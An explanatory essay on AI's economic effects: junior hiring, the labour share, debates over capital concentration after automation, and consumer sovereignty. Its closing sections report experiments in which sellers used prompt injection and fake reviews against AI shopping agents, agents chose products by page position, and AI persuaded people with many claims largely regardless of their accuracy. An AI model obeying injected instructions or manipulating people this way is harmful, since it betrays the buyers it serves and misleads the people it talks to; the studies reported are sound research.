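- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. Comparing occupations with similar proportions of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18% to 9%. This may remove a rival explanation, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or it may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.
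- Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their relative decline began in mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed group. About 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took them below where they started.
- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13% in the ADP data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey result is compatible with no gap at all.

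The survey comparison is the most worrying, because ADP's clients are larger than average and the sample overrepresents workers in occupations exposed to AI. The pattern may be real in these firms but much weaker in the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. A new employee who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, so a firm has less reason to hire beginners. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with (the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77).

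Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted, on its own, a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared.

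Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from payroll records. Allowing for remote work reduces their gap only from 18% to 15%, and they find a similar pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted less junior hiring, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and job advertisements. Payrolls are better evidence of employment because they record whom firms employ, but these cover only ADP's clients in one country.

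The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also inconclusive. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. AI could still have prolonged a decline that something else started. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and treats this as evidence against AI as the main cause. The rise is good evidence that the job market is weak in general, but it can't rule out an additional effect of AI on exposed occupations.

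Comparing the same occupations across industries that use AI to different degrees should help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because an occupation suits remote work about equally well in any industry. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) makes this comparison across 198 industries and finds that jobs made up largely of carrying out tasks did not grow more slowly where firms had adopted AI earlier. Its main measure of adoption is the proportion of AI specialists an industry employed in 2016. This is a rough guide to who uses chatbots today, but measures of actual adoption gave the same result.

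### From entry-level jobs to labour's share

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the direct effect on the labour share would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19% shortfall among those workers comes to about 1% of all employment. If the missing workers would have earned average pay, and output stayed the same without them, the labour share would be roughly half a percentage point lower. Young workers earn less than average, so the effect would be smaller.

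AI could also lower labour's share without anyone losing a job. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% at European firms without reducing employment, and that wages were higher at the firms that used it. If those firms' prices stay the same, labour's share of what they produce falls unless pay per worker rises by at least 4%.

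Evidence on pay is mixed. Lambert and Schindler report that Azar and colleagues (2025), using American CVs and job advertisements, found average wages 4.5% lower at firms exposed to AI, and starting pay for junior jobs 6.3% lower. They also report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found little effect on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish study matched surveys of who used AI to official employment records, which makes it more reliable on the effects of using AI. But two years may be too short for firms to reorganise, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

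*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* measures the labour share directly in Chinese listed companies. It estimates how much each company uses AI from the text of its annual reports, and links a 10-point increase in that measure to a labour share 2.3 points higher. It attributes the increase to AI working alongside skilled employees. The 2.3 points are about 17% of the average share, so the average is only 13% or 14%. That is far too low for a share of national income, so the study probably divides pay by sales. The link may also exist because companies that write a lot about AI were already hiring expensive engineers.

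How widely firms use AI limits the effect it can have had so far. Census figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) show that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by firm size. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions. On balance, the executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term.

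Studies of individual firms can also miss the effect of spending shifting between firms. If spending moves from a company with a large payroll to one that sells computing power and employs few people, the national labour share falls even if each company's own labour share stays the same. The growth of superstar firms may have lowered the national share in this way before generative AI. Detecting a similar shift caused by AI would take records of pay and output for both the firms that use AI and the firms that supply it.

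## Who receives the income that no longer goes to wages

When wages make up a smaller share of national income, the owners of capital receive a larger share, and a small minority owns most of the capital. If everybody owned about the same amount, a falling labour share would do little harm, because people would gain as owners roughly what they lost as workers.

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI and robots can do all the work, nearly all income will come from owning things. Concentrated ownership would then matter far more than it does in a small industry. In their example, two companies grow between 60% and 80% of America's carrots, but carrots bring in so little of the country's income that this hardly affects how income is distributed. Without heavy redistribution, they expect nearly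 everything to end up belonging to the people who were richest at the start, or to their heirs.

### Why more capital has usually meant higher wages

Trammell and Patel were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate until something like a war interrupts it. He reasoned that rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. Piketty credited the better managers and wider choice of investments that a large fund can afford.

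Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to run it. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, each of which earns its owner $10 a year. The owners buy another 100, but there are no extra workers to run them, so each machine now earns only $4. The owners have twice as much capital, but their income has fallen from $1,000 to $800. Workers, meanwhile, have more equipment, so they produce more and can ask for more pay. This limits how far the rich can raise their share of income by saving.

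This works only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, whereas Piketty's argument required it to be above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital.

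In the mid-twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income was lower too. Piketty took this as evidence that the elasticity is above 1, since below 1 scarcer capital should have received a larger share. But both governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, which may explain its lower share. The economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and allows properly for depreciation and changing prices. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate supports Piketty, but most of the evidence is against him.

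### What changes under full automation

When robots can build, run and repair other robots, owners can add more of them without hiring workers. Each additional robot then earns about as much as the last, however many there are, so the owners' income grows in proportion to their capital. They no longer have to pay out part of that income in higher wages to compete for scarce workers.

In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. They say people might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but claim that wages would be a tiny part of total income.

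Other ways of catching up with the rich also depend on labour. Young people now build savings from their wages. Poor countries grow quickly by importing machines that make their workers more productive. Founders of new companies, some of whom start with little, overtake the heirs of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect all of this to weaken or stop when machines do the work, including founding companies. Selling minerals and energy would help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes a further problem in a "rent-importing host" country, where ownership of capital gradually passes to foreigners, whom a wealth tax on residents can't reach.

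### How unevenly Americans own capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for incomes before redistribution in the United States and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth and corrected it after the bank UBS took down the report they had used.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

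If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital became equally productive, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because people with little wealth mostly own capital that would be less productive than average. Roughly half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. The land under it is also unlikely to make the owner rich, because land is much cheaper elsewhere. The price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

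Shares in companies are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is much more concentrated:

| American households by wealth | Part of all publicly traded shares they owned in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If everybody within each group owned the same amount, these figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90. The true figure cannot be lower, because evening out the holdings within a group while keeping the group's total the same can only lower the coefficient. Trammell and Patel conclude that the true figure is probably well above 0.90, although they mistakenly say that 0.90 is not strictly a minimum. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

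Trammell and Patel imagine an automated economy in which everybody pays the same tax rate, saves the same proportion of income, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. Income inequality would settle at a high level, which they illustrate with a Gini of 0.95. They did not calculate this figure, but it is in line with how unevenly people own shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

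In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) expects existing inequality of wealth and political influence to magnify the harm AI does.

### Small differences, compounded

People save different proportions of their income and earn different returns, and these differences compound. If two people each invest $100,000 and reinvest all their returns, one earning 5% a year and the other 4%, the first will have about $1.15 million after 50 years and the second about $711,000. The first will then have 61% more than the second, and after a century 2.6 times as much.

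The same gap opens if both earn 5% but one of them spends a fifth of the income, because her fortune grows by only 4% a year. If automation raised returns to 30%, the gap would widen much faster, and after 50 years the person who reinvested everything would have more than ten times as much as the one who spent a fifth.

Rich people can get higher returns partly because finding good investments has fixed costs, which matter less to somebody with a billion dollars than to somebody with a thousand. They can also invest in private companies, which don't sell their shares on a stock exchange. In the United States, private companies' share of all corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote. One explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it prefers not to describe in public. Small investors have to guess what that technology is worth because,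 unlike large investors, they can't send experts to examine it.

The 19% measures how much corporate capital is closed to most savers, not whether private companies earn more. Savers can get some exposure to private companies through listed companies that own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could also narrow the gap by making it cheaper to value private companies or pool small savings. But they doubt that the poor would ever earn higher returns than the rich, which would be necessary for their wealth to converge if the rich also saved more.

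### Albrecht's reply

The economist Brian Albrecht answered the essay within weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI may make workers easy to replace and that capital's share of income may then rise a long way, but he doubts that it would approach 100%. He argues that this would require either that machines and people be perfectly interchangeable or that capital keep growing forever.

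In the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, workers who are interchangeable with machines still earn what it would cost to use a machine instead, so his view that they would be worthless goes too far. Their share of income disappears only as machines multiply, so the argument depends on whether capital can keep growing.

Investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover the value it loses each year and the return people want for saving instead of spending. Albrecht suggests that fast-improving AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models come out, and that savers might want a 3% return. The next machine would then have to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already were. If returns fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to its owners.

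Depreciation is a weaker obstacle than it seems from the 33%, because hardware becomes obsolete when the same computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 this year and an equally good one costs $700 next year. This year's chip has to earn $330 in its first year, but next year's has to earn only $231 for the same work. Investors can therefore keep adding computing power even if each chip earns less than the one before.

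Shortages are a better reason to expect returns to fall. Machines need land, energy and materials, and if any of these ran out, extra machines would add little. But workers would not necessarily benefit, since much of the income might go to whoever owned the land or energy.

Who owns capital matters well before capital receives all national income. If capital received 70% of national income and people owned all of it as unevenly as they own listed shares, the richest tenth would get about 65% of national income from capital alone, and the poorest half would get less than 1%.

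### Who would pay a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 5% a year after tax. If the state takes half the return, a machine has to earn 10% before anybody will pay for it, so nobody builds machines that would earn between 5% and 10%. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it. Handing the revenue to workers wouldn't help in this model, because in the long run they lose at least as much in wages as the tax brings in.

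This reasoning requires returns to have already fallen to the lowest level that savers will accept, and in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, they never fall that far. If machines earn 50% a year and investors need 33%, the state can take ten percentage points and investors will still build more. Nobody has to pay the owners extra to make up for the tax, so the owners bear it, although their capital grows more slowly. Capital can therefore be a good thing to tax while it accumulates explosively, which Albrecht denies, provided that it accumulates without limit. His objection is strongest for the years before capital accumulates this way, when most people still live on wages and a heavy tax on capital could lower them.

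Trammell and Patel would tax capital in an automated economy, though they concede that this would slow growth even more than it does now. In another note from January 2026, they agree with critics that a tax on consumption could make spending power more equal, but say it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

### When all income goes to the owners

Capital's share could also approach 100% even if machines never take over every human task. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) assumes that tasks are complements and that machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so some always remain. The paper uses the term "capital dominance" for an economy in which labour's share falls towards zero.

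If people work a constant number of hours, their production formula implies that labour keeps a stable share only when

fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year < (1 − σ) × g

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and g is the rate at which capital could grow if machines did everything. Korinek and Suh's model has the same race between automation and capital accumulation. With σ at 0.5 and g at 18%, the limit is 9% a year, as in their simulations. If g were only 4%, the limit would be 2%.

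People choose their hours in Bond and Kremens's model, which complicates the formula. From a rough first calculation in their 2024 draft, Bond and Kremens concluded that the United States was automating too slowly for capital dominance. They used Acemoglu's 2024 forecast of how much AI would automate over ten years. AI has improved quickly since then, so the existence of a threshold speed is more useful than their estimate of whether the country is above it.

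Their model has two kinds of household, which differ only in how much they lose each year by holding capital, whether through fees, poor choices or lack of access to good investments. Households that lose more accumulate less capital and live mainly from work. They also work longer hours to make up for their poor returns, and the extra labour pushes down wages for everybody in their position. This makes capital dominance more likely.

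Cheap index funds, which let anybody buy a small piece of hundreds of companies, therefore raise the return on workers' savings and reduce the pressure to work longer for less. Bond and Kremens suggest that the growth of private equity and venture capital may do the opposite by widening the gap in returns.

### Would people spend their money on people?

Another objection to Trammell and Patel is that demand for concerts, care and other things people want from a human could keep labour's share high. Trammell took it seriously enough to build a case for it. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, describes a consumer whose satisfaction is

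10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has and L the amount of human-made ones. However much she has, machine-made goods can bring her at most ten units of satisfaction and human-made ones at most one, so she has only a mild taste for human work. But she eventually has so many machine-made goods that another one hardly improves her life. With one unit of human-made goods and two of machine-made goods, she spends 12% of her money on the human-made ones. With five units of machine-made goods she spends 52% on them, and with ten she spends 99%.

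Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall, mainly because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. Mongolians eventually bought cars and smartphones, although an economist there in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, rivals kept inventing alternatives to Coca-Cola's original drink, so its share of the American soft drink market fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though plenty of people still like it.

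He also doubts that the richest people would spend most of their money on human services. Some would rather compete to own the most, and those who reinvest to do so end up with a growing share of all wealth. In principle, just two such people could drive labour's share of income to zero.

Soft drinks may be a poor guide to how people value things made by other people. In an experiment by Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, people paying real money for art prints offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one made by AI. When the print was one of 500, the price of the human-made one dropped a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas described the experiment in a June 2026 interview with Patel and said economists lack the data to tell how large such preferences are across the economy. In the same interview, Trammell said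 that the future "could go either way", although he still expected capital's share to rise.

Even if labour kept some share of income, inequality might not be much lower. Labour's share could settle below 5%, or most of it could go to a few famous performers. Trammell notes that either outcome would leave ordinary workers in much the same position as if labour's share were zero.

### Whether people would own the capital at all

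Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but objects to the premises, several of which they leave unstated. They assume that people stay in control, that people rather than AI systems own most of the capital, and that courts or somebody else will enforce property rights over fortunes of any size. If AI systems may own property and are the best investors, the argument about patient savers applies to them too, and the AI systems end up with nearly everything. Kulveit likewise argues that the human share of capital could go to zero along with the human share of labour.

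Zvi also thinks that if the premises did hold, the problem would be easy to live with, because society would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable. He sees little harm in someone else owning a galaxy. Patel finds such inequality hard to justify even when nobody is poor. Zvi accepts that people are often right to fear concentrated wealth because it can buy political power, and that power could also put the small tax at risk.

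Trammell and Patel present their essay as an exploration of what follows if AI makes Piketty's model correct, so these objections limit what it can predict but don't refute it. They argue that people might keep a say in government even without economic power, because many of them could still do a great deal of damage. That is a weak reason to assume that property rights and taxes would keep working as they do now.

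If markets kept working, capital income could replace wages as purchasing power. But at a return of 4%, replacing a wage of $50,000 a year takes $1.25 million of capital. If returns rose to 30%, about $170,000 would be enough, but that is still out of reach for the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest. People without capital would lose their influence on what the economy produces when they lost their wages, unless the state taxed the owners of capital or spread its ownership, for instance through a public wealth fund.

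## How consumer choice directs production, and what weakens it

Money gives people influence over production because firms make what sells. In *Economists and the Public* (1936), the English economist William Hutt called this influence consumer sovereignty. He wrote that the consumer has power over society "through his power to demand (or refrain from demanding)", and is sovereign as long as he has not handed that power to political institutions for authoritarian use. Hutt worried about governments deciding for people what to produce.

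Economists use the term "consumer sovereignty" for two claims. One is that buyers decide what firms produce by choosing what to pay for. The other is that people are the best judges of what is good for them. Buyers can direct production even when what they buy makes them worse off. For example, a smoker who wishes she could stop still helps keep tobacco farmers in business.

### From a purchase to a new plantation

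Suppose growers sell coffee beans at $200 a sack. This just covers their costs, including a normal return (the minimum return investors need, given the risk, to invest at all). Then more people take up coffee. The existing trees can't produce more this year, so roasters bid against each other and the price rises to $260. Growers now earn $60 a sack more than they need, so they plant more trees, without having to know why people want more coffee. The new trees take three or four years to bear fruit, and the extra beans then push the price back towards $200. Most of the extra profit disappears, but more land is now growing coffee.

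In a market, wants count in proportion to the money behind them, so one rich household can outweigh a majority. Suppose nine households in a village each spend $30,000 a year and a tenth spends $300,000. The village has one free plot of land, with room for either a clinic or a riding school. The nine would each pay $1,000 a year for a clinic, and the tenth would pay $10,000 a year for a riding school. Each household is offering the same share of its budget, one thirtieth. The owner of the plot builds the riding school because it would bring in $10,000 and the clinic only $9,000, even though the clinic would win a vote by nine to one.

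If the village had more land, somebody could build both. Markets have an advantage over votes here, because a small group can get what it wants as long as it covers the cost. But many products have a large cost that doesn't depend on how many people buy them. Say it costs $1 billion to design a cheap small car, and each car sells for $2,000 more than it costs to build. The manufacturer then needs 500,000 buyers to break even. If only 400,000 people can afford the car, the firm won't design it, and all 400,000 go without a car they would have bought at full price. So when ordinary buyers lose purchasing power, some products can become unavailable to everyone.

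Consumer choice serves people well only if they have money to spend and their purchases reflect what they want. AI could weaken both conditions. It could concentrate purchasing power by replacing paid workers, and it could make purchases reflect people's wants less closely by choosing for them or persuading them to buy things they would not otherwise buy.

### Where wants come from

Economists debated long before AI whether people's wants are their own. John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Affluent Society* (1958), argued that producers in a rich country create many of the wants they satisfy, both by advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. If a firm spends $10 million making people want a new breakfast cereal and then sells them $50 million of it, the sales are not evidence that anyone lacked anything before the campaign. Galbraith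 concluded that America made too many private goods of this kind and spent too little on things like schools and parks.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people are born with very few wants, perhaps only for food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest from others. But he argued that nobody would want to read novels if nobody had ever written one, and that this doesn't make novels worthless. He also accepted that producers influence what people want, but denied that any one producer can determine it, because each is only one influence among many.

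Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't determine how much it matters. But his claim that producers have limited influence over what people want is empirical, and it could stop being true. It held when advertisers had thirty-second television slots and rivals' advertisements followed theirs.

### How unevenly Americans spend

Estimates of the richest tenth's share of American consumer spending differ by a factor of about two. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reports the most famous estimate, 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025, by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics. Moody's later changed its method to allow for taxes and estimated 45.8% for the whole of 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks households what they spend, estimates 22.9% for 2024.

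The Federal Reserve published Devens's *Measuring Spending in the Survey of Consumer Finances* (2026) on 9 October 2026. According to 城北徐公's column on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *財經視野｜美國前1%家庭坐擁32.5%財富 誰來消費？* (2026), the paper estimates that the top tenth of US households account for about 28% of spending, whether ranked by income or by wealth.

These shares are easier to compare with the village if one works out how much an average household in the top tenth spends for every dollar that an average household in the other nine tenths spends:

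| Estimate | Top tenth's share of spending | Spending per dollar spent by other households |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, mid-2025, before revision | 49.2% | $8.70 |
| Moody's, 2025, revised | 45.8% | $7.60 |
| Federal Reserve, published October 2026 | about 28% | $3.50 |
| Government prototype series, 2023 | 25.7% | $3.10 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 2024 | 22.9% | $2.70 |

In the village the figure was $10, so the village is more unequal than America on any of these estimates.

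Moody's infers each income group's spending by using data on people's assets to estimate how much the group saves, then subtracting that from its disposable income. If a group has $100 after tax and saves $30, but Moody's estimates that it saves only $10, its spending will appear to be $90 instead of $70. Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, points out that the top tenth gets about half of all income before tax but only 30% to 37% after taxes and benefits. Rich people also save a larger share of their income, so their share of spending should be lower still. Zandi told Bloomberg that he wouldn't "die on the hill" of the 45% figure, but he insists that the share has risen a lot over the past 30 to 35 years.

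The Bureau's survey probably errs in the other direction. *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the survey captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts, and the people with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer questions about money. The prototype series in the table scales the survey up to match the national accounts, but still uses the survey to estimate who buys what. The Federal Reserve's survey deliberately includes extra high-income households, and its 28% figure is compatible with Levy's reasoning, so that figure is the most believable of the five.

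It is also unclear whether spending has become more concentrated. In the prototype series, the top tenth's share was 26.3% in 2000, slightly higher than in 2023. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used a version of Moody's method and found that the top fifth's share rose from 53% in the 1990s to 57% in 2020–2025, according to AP's *The wealthy ramp up spending while other Americans tread water* (2026). That rise was slow, and most of it came too early for AI to have played any part.

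Spending is far more evenly spread than ownership. The richest tenth of households hold 68.9% of American wealth, as 城北徐公 reports from Federal Reserve data. If people spent in proportion to what they own, a household in the top tenth would spend about $20 for every dollar spent by a household outside it, instead of the current $3.50. This overstates how unequal spending would become if wages disappeared, because the rich would save much of their income and the state would presumably pay something to everybody else. Still, the difference gives a rough idea of how much wages and benefits now spread influence over production.

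### What AI agents buy

People who still have money can also lose influence if they stop choosing what to spend it on. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already leave some choices to recommendation algorithms, and they expect AI to take on many more. AI agents can carry out a task in several steps on their own, such as finding a product and paying for it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT.

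Researchers from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI tested what AI shopping agents choose in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They told the agent to pick something suitable for a typical person who had given no particular requirements. Across 500 scenarios per category, they randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it had a label such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick".

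All three AI models they studied in detail preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. They also favoured the top row, although a product's place on the page tells the buyer nothing about it here. Allouah and colleagues described the choices with a standard formula, in which each product gets a score U and

chance of choosing product j = e^(Uⱼ) ÷ (sum of e^U over all eight products)

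For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and its price subtracted 1.623 × ln(price). Moving up a row therefore makes up for a price increase by a factor of m when

1.623 × ln(m) = 1.224, so m ≈ 2.1

The agent was as likely to buy a stapler for $21 in the top row as the same stapler for $10 in the bottom row, if the formula holds over such a wide range of prices. The equivalent top-row price was about $19 for GPT-4.1 and about $12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain list of products instead of a web page.

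The agents also made simpler mistakes. When eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 did not pick it in about 29% of trials.

How the agents filled in preferences that the buyer hadn't stated matters more for consumer sovereignty. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. None of the models bought certain brands of stapler. If a hundred people shop for themselves, a few will choose an unpopular stapler because they like its shape, and that may be enough to keep its maker in business. If they all leave the choice to the same agent and don't mention shape, the maker could lose all of those sales. Sales could also shift without any customer changing her mind. When Google replaced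 a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one, and its purchases moved between products.

Sellers can take advantage of how AI shopping agents choose by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases the new text made no clear difference. In the rest it raised the product's market share, sometimes by a lot. One phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points when the shopping agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The phone cover was no better than before, so the extra money rewarded its maker for writing what the agent responded to.

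### Agents on both sides of the sale

A shop might use an agent too. To see what happens when it does, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which one set of AI agents shopped for customers and another set sold for restaurants or building contractors. In the larger version, 100 customers faced 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as live music, and got no benefit from an order that lacked any of them. Her agent had to search, ask the businesses questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers measured how well it did as

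customer's gain = value of a suitable order (or zero if it was unsuitable) − price paid

and set the value at twice the average price of what she wanted.

The most damaging bias was that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted first offers in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted third ones. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although the bias was weaker when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A restaurant in such a market would earn more by speeding up its replies than by improving its food. Over time it would spend its money on computer servers instead of cooks, for the same reason that the coffee growers planted more trees.

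More choice also left customers worse off. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, their customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this isn't its best performance.) Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting unsuitable businesses brings in bad early offers, which the agents then accept.

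Both experiments used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best available. Each new release had failed to follow instructions less often, so some of the simpler mistakes may have disappeared. Position bias is harder to predict, because it changed direction with a software update instead of shrinking.

### Why an agent might still shop better than a person

Neither experiment compared agents with people doing the same shopping, and people are not very good at it. They too favour products that are at the top of a page or recommended by the platform. Allouah and colleagues found that the agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers are in published estimates.

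Agents have a large advantage over people because they can compare many sellers quickly. Few people will spend an hour phoning six plumbers to save $20, so plumbers have little reason to compete over that $20. If an agent can ask all six at once, a lower price or better service will win more customers, and consumer choice will direct production more precisely than it does now. Some of this benefit appeared in the simulated market. Even with an imperfect search engine, agents built on the leading commercial models got better results for their customers than they would have by picking at random among businesses with the right dishes, or by picking the cheapest of them without checking the amenities. When given the three best matches to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

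Agents may also be harder to fool. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses use fake awards, invented reviews and false warnings about their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, especially against prompt injection, in which a business hides instructions to the agent in its description. With these models, the business using prompt injection often received all of the money. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a "Sponsored" label made all three agents less likely to choose a product. It reduced a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

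The newest models in that shop also made almost no errors when the buyer named a budget, a colour or a brand. So agents seem to follow the preferences people state and fall back on their own habits for the rest. This makes delegation fairly harmless for printer paper but riskier for clothes, holidays and anything else where people find out what they want by looking around.

### AI as a salesperson

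AI systems that shop for people can also sell to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mostly from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

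The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the same AI, they were still 4.1 points behind.

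AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

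The fourth experiment came closest to selling something. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for that charity raised it by 7 pence.

The threefold advantage may not carry over to selling cars, because people give away a pound they have just received more easily than their wages, and children's charities are popular. The volunteers had also agreed to talk for ten minutes or more, which few people would do with an advertisement. But people might well talk that long with an assistant they already use every day, if it were set up to sell something.

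Persuasion also faded, which would worry a shop less than a political campaign, because a salesperson only needs people to stay convinced until they pay, not until election day. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable after about four and a half months.

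Sellers may not even need to know much about their customers to persuade them, though the evidence is conflicting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group in which personalisation had only small effects.

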